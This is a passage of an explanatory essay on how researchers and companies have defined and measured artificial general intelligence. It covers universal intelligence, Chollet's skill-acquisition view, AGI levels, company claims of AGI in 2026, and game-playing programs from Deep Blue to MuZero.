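- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
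- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- **Σ** means adding up the weighted rewards, and **Υ** (upsilon) is the result.

Suppose only two environments existed. The first rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", and its shortest program is 3 bits long. The second is chess, whose shortest program is 10 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Deep Blue, which can only play chess, gets a reward of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so its score is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that keeps a table of what followed its last two moves soon learns the alternating pattern. It gets a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0 at chess, so its score is 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.11, which is about 115 times Deep Blue's.

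Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of result, since Deep Blue fails at even trivial tasks outside chess. They describe a series of simple agents that the formula ranks in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that remembers which action earned a reward last time does better, and one that remembers two steps does better still. An agent that also looks ahead ranks above these. It will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, to get the large reward on the way down, while the others mostly rest at the bottom for a small one.

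Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those keep running, and there is no general method for determining whether they will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter accepted this, saying that they were offering a definition and not a test. They compared it to the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could build a regular sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests. This is a fair defence, and the same worry applies to every benchmark, since developers can build a system to suit its tasks.

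For a practical version, they suggested running an agent in a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which describes the original measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that more computing brings an estimate closer to the true value but never makes it certain that the estimate has reached it.

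The weighting is more controversial. Legg and Hutter based it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A fairly complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter argued that since intelligent agents favour simple explanations, a measure of intelligence should reward them on average for doing so.

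*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because people's preference for 10 over 58 does not show that simple tasks should count for nearly everything, as they do under the formula. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. Little of what people do for a living could plausibly be described in 100 bits, which is about twelve typed characters.

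The score also depends on the programming language in which K measures program length (formally, the "reference machine" that runs the programs). In a language with chess built in as a single command, chess might take 3 bits and the alternating game 10. Deep Blue would then score 0.125 in the two-environment example and the learner about 0.0009, reversing their ranking.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores almost at the top of the scale under some reference machine. That reference machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently stops rewarding an agent once it departs from the chosen behaviour.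 The same method can put AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, almost at the bottom. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

That conclusion is slightly too strong for practical purposes, because Leike and Hutter describe their own reference machines as unnatural, and their proof leaves open whether reasonable choices would give similar rankings. But they report that nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, so the formula does not give the single absolute scale it seems to.

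Legg and Hutter's measure would not settle what counts as human level. They were unsure whether a person would outscore some of the learning algorithms of the time, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the eyes, ears and skin. Adams and colleagues likewise write in their roadmap that human intelligence is biased towards the kinds of environment in which people grow up, which nobody has managed to describe formally.

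### Lists of requirements

Other researchers approached the problem from the engineering side, at an October 2008 workshop at the University of Michigan on how to compare the systems people were actually building. In the resulting paper, *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues (2009) wrote that none of the definitions Legg and Hutter had reviewed gave practical guidance for making such comparisons.

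They considered broad competence the most important requirement for a human-level system, and they expected such a system would rarely do anything in the best possible way. Even within one subject, it should be able to do several things. Deep Blue could only play chess, but a human-level system that knows chess should also be able to teach it, comment on a game, and take up variants such as Kriegspiel, in which the players cannot see each other's pieces.

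Laird and colleagues also named properties that evaluators might measure. Two of them set people apart from most programs of the time:

- **Taskability** is the extent to which a system can accept or think up a new task and start on it, without a programmer who understands its insides.
- **Instructability** is how well it can take in knowledge and skills from somebody else.

They were particularly worried about what a system's builders put in beforehand. Good performance on a task may reflect clever engineering for that task and reveal little about the underlying design. When a US Air Force programme compared four designs on a few tasks, one lesson was that such built-in content is hard to control for. They therefore suggested measuring how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs to reach a given standard on a new task. The 1,500 separate programs that get full marks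 on the employment test would do badly on this measure.

Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, described eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, and derived twelve requirements from them. In the slightly modified version that the roadmap uses, the environment is complex and keeps changing, other agents affect the results, tasks can be new, and the agent has limited computing power and a long life. These characteristics lead to requirements because, for example, an agent that lives for years in a changing world has to learn gradually as it goes, and one with limited computing power must sometimes act before it has finished thinking. The first requirement is that no one should have to reprogram the agent for new tasks.

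A checklist like this can show what a design lacks, but it produces no score, and Laird and Wray assumed that a system could meet every requirement and still fall short of human level. Some requirements also concern how a system works internally rather than what it can do, such as the requirement that the agent "realize a symbol system". Researchers might still disagree about whether a neural network met that requirement even if it could do everything a person can.

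### The 2012 roadmap

The roadmap by Adams and colleagues came from a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Its twelve contributors thought human intelligence was too varied to measure on a comprehensive, fine-grained scale, so they took Nilsson's employment test as the final goal and looked for milestones toward it. They proposed seven scenarios, each combining tasks with a place to do them, and arranged them along the stages of child development. In one, the machine works through a primary school's reading curriculum. In another, it joins a real high-school class as a figure on a big screen, and the evaluation includes a survey of the other students.

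General video-game learning is the scenario that has most in common with later tests. Its aim is success at a wide range of games, not human-level play at any single one, and the rules are strict:

- The range includes new games that the developers do not know before the competition.
- The system gets only what a player gets, which is picture and sound from the game and a controller to play it with. It has no access to the game's program or internal state.
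- It has to work out what the game is about by trying things. The game's own score reaches it as a kind of pleasure or pain.
- The results include both how well it does and how long it takes to learn.

The games could start with something simpler than Pong and go up to three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*.

Any game-playing result can be held against these rules. A system that its developers tuned for one famous game breaks the first, and a harness that reads the player's position out of the game's memory breaks the second. The last rule is the least precise, because time to learn could mean hours on the clock or hours of play. A program that runs 1,000 copies of a game side by side gets 1,000 hours of practice in one hour. (ARC-AGI-3, a much later benchmark made of unfamiliar games, counts actions instead.)

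The coffee test, or Wozniak test, comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the roadmap's version, the robot starts outside the front door. It has to ring or knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and what it needs to make coffee, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically, and the householder has no connection with the robot's builders. It also has to cope if it has knocked on the wrong door or if part of the equipment is missing. For example, a missing top stops a percolator from working but not a drip pot.

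Adams and colleagues thought this test would be extremely difficult to cheat on. They argued that because kitchens vary so much, the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. They may be right, but predictions of this kind have often been wrong. In 1958, MIRI notes, leading researchers wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but Deep Blue succeeded at chess without doing so. MIRI also cites Google's driverless car, which relied on very precise maps that its engineers had made in advance.

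After the workshop, the Foresight Institute's *AI* doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the coffee test. It expected robots to become usable in another decade and skilful in the decade after that, which would be about 2030.

The roadmap's contributors saw that a developer could pass any long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each task and adding a simple switch to pick the right one. They called this weakness the "big switch statement". To avoid it, they proposed setting a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a place the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. The tasks would cover 14 areas of ability, from memory and planning to social interaction. They thought that if a system did well on tasks covering half of these areas in several scenarios, its creators could fairly claim very substantial progress. This measure has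 the same problem as the employment test, because the percentage depends on how someone divides up the list.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The proposals so far mostly measure what a system can do, and only some of them take account of how it came to be able to do it. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made this the centre of his definition. For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the intelligence of a system is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three things:

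- **Priors** are what the system knows or can do before it starts.
- **Experience** is the practice and data it gets while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is, roughly, how far the situations in which it must perform differ from those it has met.

Suppose two programs learn the same card game and end up winning equally often, but one needed 50 games and the other five million. If both started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, although their skill is identical. Researchers call its advantage sample efficiency, meaning that it needs little experience to reach a given level. But its 50 games would be much less impressive if its designers had given it a table of the best moves before it started. Chollet therefore insists on controlling for both prior knowledge and experience. With unlimited amounts of either, he argues, developers can produce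 great skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises.

Universal intelligence captures part of this, because an agent that learns fast earns more reward and so gets a higher score. But the formula doesn't lower the score for what the agent knew at the start. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could do well by storing a long table of the moves AIXI would make. Such a program would learn nothing, and Chollet's definition would treat the table as a prior.

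Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure with no human bias. He thinks intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, and that developers of general AI should compare it with human intelligence and start it with basic knowledge similar to what humans have. This makes his definition much easier to turn into a test, but it is no longer universal. It also avoids the possibility of a person scoring below a simple algorithm.

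The definition is difficult to apply to a language model. The model's training text may contain thousands of examples of a task, or explanations of it, and outsiders usually cannot check. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing new tasks, but they have to keep doing so because published tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Even with new tasks, it is unclear how to compare a model's priors with those of a person, who has years of experience seeing and handling things.

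The definition may also not cover everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that such a broad notion reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. This doubt seems right, because someone who learned slowly but had mastered medicine, law and carpentry would strike most people as intelligent. An employer would probably prefer that person to an untrained quick learner, and that person would also do better on the employment test.

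Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. In people the two tend to go together, so an exam that tests one gives some information about the other. But a machine can have great skill and very little ability to acquire more. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

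## How large companies adopted the aim, and the objections to it

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and helped write the universal intelligence formula, also took the goal into business. After his doctorate he joined a neuroscience unit at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to the website Neuron Makers, the company's mission is to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else."

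### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's first money came through the futurists. According to one *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to a convention called the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attended the Bethesda workshop. Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. According to another *Book review* of the book, Thiel invested partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream.

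The founders wanted an AI that would be useful for almost anything, and they began by training programs on Atari games such as *Pong* and *Breakout*. A program's only view of the game was the pixels on the screen. It started with no knowledge of how to play and learned by reinforcement learning. This is close to the video-game scenario in the 2012 roadmap. It also suited a small company, because games have built-in scores, a program can play them thousands of times without breaking anything, and the founders could reuse the same code for different games.

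DeepMind published its first Atari results in 2013. In January 2014, when the company was a little over three years old, Google bought it for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Hassabis was not keen to join Google, but he disliked spending his time raising money.

### OpenAI and its charter

DeepMind's progress helped bring about OpenAI, its main rival. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces OpenAI partly to conversations about DeepMind between Thiel and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

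Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, describes his own path to OpenAI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He had read Turing's 1950 paper and was struck by its suggestion of a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. When he asked to do AI research as a student at Harvard, his professors showed him language programs that relied heavily on hand-coding, and he decided this approach would never lead to AGI. Deep learning persuaded him that something had changed. In 2015 he left the payments company Stripe and joined Altman, who proposed making OpenAI a non-profit.

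By November 2015 the founders planned to train a system to look at the pixels on a screen and use a keyboard and mouse, so that in principle it could do anything people do at a computer. They too started with games. In April 2018 OpenAI's communications director, Clark (2018), told the US Congress about the organization's programs for the video game *Dota 2* and said OpenAI's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity."

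In the charter it published the same month, OpenAI called the goal AGI and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI also promised that if another project that cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

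### Language models and the Microsoft contract

Language models turned human-level AI from a distant ambition into a commercial plan. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, and Brockman recalls that in the first week its makers felt that something they had only dreamed about had become real, because the model could give a sensible answer to almost any question. OpenAI expected much less of ChatGPT, which it released that November with a weaker model, mainly to prepare its infrastructure for GPT-4. It had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success led Google to merge DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023.

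Some researchers began to say that the goal was in sight. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the dispute to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. By April 2026 Brockman thought the debate about how far text models could go was over. "It is going to go to AGI," he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

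Meanwhile, OpenAI had a contract that depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it agreed to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this clause changed. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract, and in 2023 the companies agreed, according to documents leaked a year later, that AGI would mean systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

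The day before, Altman (2026) had published a new statement of OpenAI's aims, *Our principles*. It mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and does not define it or repeat the promise to stop competing. Altman says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The old promise would have been hard to keep without a definition, because someone has to recognise that a rival is close to AGI before OpenAI can step aside.

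### What each definition would count as success

OpenAI's economic definition resembles Nilsson's employment test but sets a higher bar, because the machine has to outperform people, not just do the job acceptably. Like Nilsson's test, it doesn't specify whether to count job titles or workers. In the earlier example of a town with five jobs, a system that beat people at the three desk jobs would do "most" of the work by job title but only a fifth of it by number of workers. The plural "systems" also allows a separate program for each job. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

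The $100 billion threshold was much more precise, but it measured commercial success, so a narrow product could meet it by selling well enough. A machine with the full range of human abilities might also miss the threshold if competition kept its price low.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, replaced the single finishing line with a scale. Their "Levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme, which has six levels of performance:

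| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | Among the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | Among the top 1% |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Deep Blue is a virtuoso narrow system. A virtuoso general system would have to reach that level across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks do not count, so a system could be a virtuoso AGI and still fail the coffee test. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated chatbots like ChatGPT as competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but only as emerging AGI overall. Two people may therefore both be right about the same chatbot if one says AGI is here, meaning level 1, and the other says it is far off, meaning level 3.

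Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues returned to a single standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult." They took the list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results, and adapted the tests psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, each count for up to 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but scored zero on storing long-term memories.

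Testing memory separately partly answers Davis's complaint that human exams take such basic abilities for granted. But adding up the points can make a system seem nearly finished when it lacks an essential ability. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet a person who forgot each day's work overnight could hold very few jobs.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) deals with this by changing how the scores combine. In place of the ordinary average it uses a family of averages:

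AGIₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 50%. The result falls to 30% as p approaches 0, and is 18% at p = −1. The final measure is the area under the curve over a range of values of p, so several strong abilities cannot make up for one very weak one.

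*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another gap in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not say whether performing well when prompted is enough. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires autonomy. A model that answered every question very well but never started a task on its own might therefore meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but not OpenAI's.

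Google DeepMind has since moved closer to the psychologists' approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), its follow-up to the levels, proposes a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This made the laboratory's definition more detailed, in the same spring that OpenAI left out its own.

### Claims that human-level AI has arrived

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, declared in an essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He separates generality from level of ability, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them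 for anything. This use of "general" is consistent, but it would also cover a machine that did everything badly, and the founders wanted one that did everything about as well as people.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* that February, made the stronger claim that it does. The four academics, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, so a fair comparison should not demand more of a machine than of a person. They also cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They write that sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next task show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism."

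That description fits some sceptics, but not people who published a scoring rule and kept to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the well-educated adult standard and finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail it, because the standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities. The two sides mostly agree about what the systems can do, but differ over whether one severe weakness disqualifies a system. People with amnesia are still intelligent, which supports Chen and colleagues on the meaning of "intelligent". But people with amnesia could not do the full range of human mental work, and matching that range was the original aim.

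The companies joined in that September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fortune (2026) reports that he tied the start of the era to Astra's ability to use a computer, which the founders had planned in 2015. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived." He had an interest in the claim because Nvidia supplied hardware for Astra's training.

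The AGI Society, which grew out of the community that Goertzel and his colleagues started, checked these statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Many other tests that researchers have proposed had not been tried on Astra. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had formalised and checked the proof.

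Under OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the most relevant evidence would be about paid work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that one of the company's benchmarks for economic work was missing from the launch.

Two veterans of the AGI community told Musser that current systems do not yet qualify as AGI. Joscha Bach, who helped write the 2012 roadmap, said that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. Chollet makes the same objection. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself. He thought it lacked a creative spark.

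The disagreement about learning is probably the most important of these. The Stratechery interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that it does not matter whether a memory sits inside the network or in a file of notes, as long as the system adapts to what its user needs. He added that notes had worked far better than anyone expected. He may be right about facts and preferences, which are easy to write down. It is less clear that notes can hold a skill, since a beginner who reads good notes on playing the violin still cannot play it.

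Hassabis still speaks of AGI as something to come. In a June 2026 talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said it could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Even Brockman was less definite in the interview than at the launch. He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", and that the founders had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

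### Whether AGI is a good goal

Some researchers think the field should stop aiming at AGI, whether or not it is close. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Two of the sixteen authors work at Google.

They call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people assume that they share a goal because they use the same word. The Microsoft contract is good evidence for this. The two companies had strong reasons to be precise, but they went from the charter's wording to a profit figure to a panel of experts, and then gave up trying to define the term.

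Critics also argue that vague goals lead to bad science, because an experiment cannot refute a claim if nobody has said what would count against it. They add that a definition of intelligence involves a choice about which abilities matter, even when it looks purely technical. They cite universal intelligence as an example, and the dispute over which reference machine to use supports their point.

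Their other complaints concern who sets the goal and why. A goal can win through luck or money rather than merit, as they think happened with OpenAI's emphasis on economic value. Few people outside the large companies have the computing power to take part, and the communities that AI affects have little say. Calling a system "general" also lets its builders put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore recommend many specific goals instead of a single one, with more people involved in choosing them. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

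Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind defend their work on the grounds that AGI needs a better definition. They say that vagueness makes the debates unproductive, and that researchers and policymakers need to know how far away such systems are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the rest. But they think the term is now so hyped that careful definitions will not fix the problem. They also think that people who want AGI as a goal usually want one vision for the whole field, which leaves little room for others.

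The field's history partly supports both sides. In the early 2000s, the argument for pursuing many goals favoured AGI, because hardly anyone was working on it. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". If the field had listened only to the majority, DeepMind might never have found an investor. Now that AGI attracts so much of the money, the same argument favours the alternatives. History also supports the demand for specific goals, since deep learning succeeded on narrow benchmarks before anyone built a general system with it.

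The critics' objection about testing is harder to answer. They cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. An engineer can list the roads and weather that a driverless car has to handle, but nobody can do that for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

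## Programs trained for board games and strategy games

A program that plays a board game is much easier to test than a machine that is supposed to do everything, because the rules fix every situation that can arise and the final position shows who won. Programs have beaten the best human players at one game after another since the 1990s, so games provide a long record of what superhuman skill at one task implies about other abilities.

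### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It chose each move by searching through its own possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on, until it had to stop. It then scored each position it had reached and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick the move that was best for itself.

Suppose Deep Blue has two possible moves. The first allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5, and the second allows replies that lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the reply with the lower score in each case, so the second move is better. If Deep Blue evaluates the second move first, it can reject the first move as soon as it finds the −5, without checking any other replies, because the second move guarantees at least 0.

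Deep Blue ran on 480 purpose-built chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It scored positions with a formula that its engineers had designed for chess. The formula combined what chess books teach about judging a position, such as how well the pawns shelter the king, with terms meant to correct the known weaknesses of chess computers.

Deep Blue's chips could generate only chess moves, and its formula measured features that other games do not have. Searching ahead works in other games too, but people would have had to write a new formula and design new chips for each one. Deep Blue's win showed that fast search and a good formula are enough to beat a world champion at chess, but it was not evidence that the machine could work out how to play a game on its own, because its engineers had done that beforehand.

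### General Game Playing

In 2005 AAAI launched the International General Game Playing Competition, in which a program receives the rules of a game only when the match starts. It has a short time to prepare and then has to play without human help.

The rules are written as statements in formal logic. In noughts and crosses, for example, one statement makes it legal to mark a square if the square is blank and it is the player's turn. Its full rules take fewer than 50 lines and those of chess take several hundred, according to *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013). A server sends each program the rules, its role and two time limits, which might be 90 seconds to prepare and 30 seconds for each move. It does not send the name of the game. If a program misses a deadline, the server picks a legal move for it.

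Many of the games were variants of familiar ones, such as draughts on a cylindrical board or noughts and crosses on nine boards at once. CADIA, the Reykjavik laboratory that built the most successful entrant, says the 2007 preliminaries included more than 40 games.

The first entrants relied on rules of thumb that make sense in many games, such as keeping plenty of moves available or leaving the opponent with few. Cluneplayer won in 2005 by using its preparation time to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each rule. A year later it lost the final because of this method. The game was a kind of draughts in which players must capture when they can, and Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent's moves. The best way it found to do this was to give away its own pieces, which the opponent then had to capture.

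The biggest improvement came with CADIA's program, CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. Finnsson and Björnsson's *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing* describes how it replaced the learned rules of thumb with simulated games. To judge a move, the program plays the game out from there many times with largely random moves and counts the wins. Almost every later entrant used some version of this method, called Monte Carlo tree search.

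The program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common way to do this is to calculate the following for each move and simulate the one with the highest value next:

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

- **n** is the number of simulated games that began with this move.
- **w** is how many of those games the program won.
- **N** is the number of simulated games for all the moves together.
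- **c** sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose the program has simulated 100 games and c is 1.

| Move | Games (n) | Wins (w) | Win rate | Bonus for being little tried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Although A has won more often, the program simulates B next because the estimate for B is less certain. If time ran out now, it would play A.

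This method needs no knowledge of strategy, but it cannot work without the rules of the game. The program uses them to simulate thousands of games and calculate exactly what each move will do. People can rarely predict the results of their actions so exactly outside games.

The competition was also limited to games with a finite number of positions, in which the players could see everything except each other's next move. Genesereth and Björnsson describe three harder versions. The first would add chance and hidden information, as in card games. In the second, the program would have to infer the rules from watching games. In the third, which they call "really general game playing", the program would get only sensors, a set of possible actions and a measure of how well it was doing. They did not expect anyone to work on the third version soon, but DeepMind's first Atari results, published the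 same year, were a step toward it.

The winning programs also played demonstration matches against people and won all of them except the first. These matches are weak evidence of superhuman ability, because in each one the program faced a single person rather than a field of experts.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In Go, two players take turns to place stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. DeepMind's solution was to have a program learn how to judge positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, introduced the result, AlphaGo. It worked in four steps:

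1. A neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. DeepMind called it a policy network.
2. The policy network improved by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. A second network, the value network, learned from these games to estimate who would win from a given position.
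4. During a match, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested which moves to explore, and the value network and quick simulated games judged where they led.

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, and in 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.

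AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and learned only from playing itself, without the human games. It used a single network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The network can learn this way because searching ahead usually finds a better move than its first guess. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search finds that the move captures a large group and spends 60% of its effort on that move. Training then raises the probability that the network gives to such moves, so the next search starts from a better guess. Training also moves the network's estimate of who is winning towards the actual result of each game. After enough rounds of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

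AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced later that year, applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind removed techniques that suited only Go, such as using the board's symmetry, but AlphaZero was still slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero. It also searched far more selectively than earlier chess programs. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, although *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million.

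*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Each trained network is therefore narrow, even though the procedure that produced it is much more general than anything in Deep Blue.

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game in its search to work out what the board would look like after each move. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), looked ahead without them. It turned the current position into an internal code and learned to predict how moves change that code. The code does not have to represent the board accurately, as long as it leads to good predictions of what to play and who will win. MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and the same method worked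 on Atari video games.

| Program | What it no longer needed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A hand-written formula for scoring positions | Expert games, the rules and some facts about Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games | The rules and the board's symmetries |
| AlphaZero | Techniques particular to Go | The rules and a new training run for each game |
| MuZero | The rules, when looking ahead | A working copy of each game to practise on and a new training run for each game |

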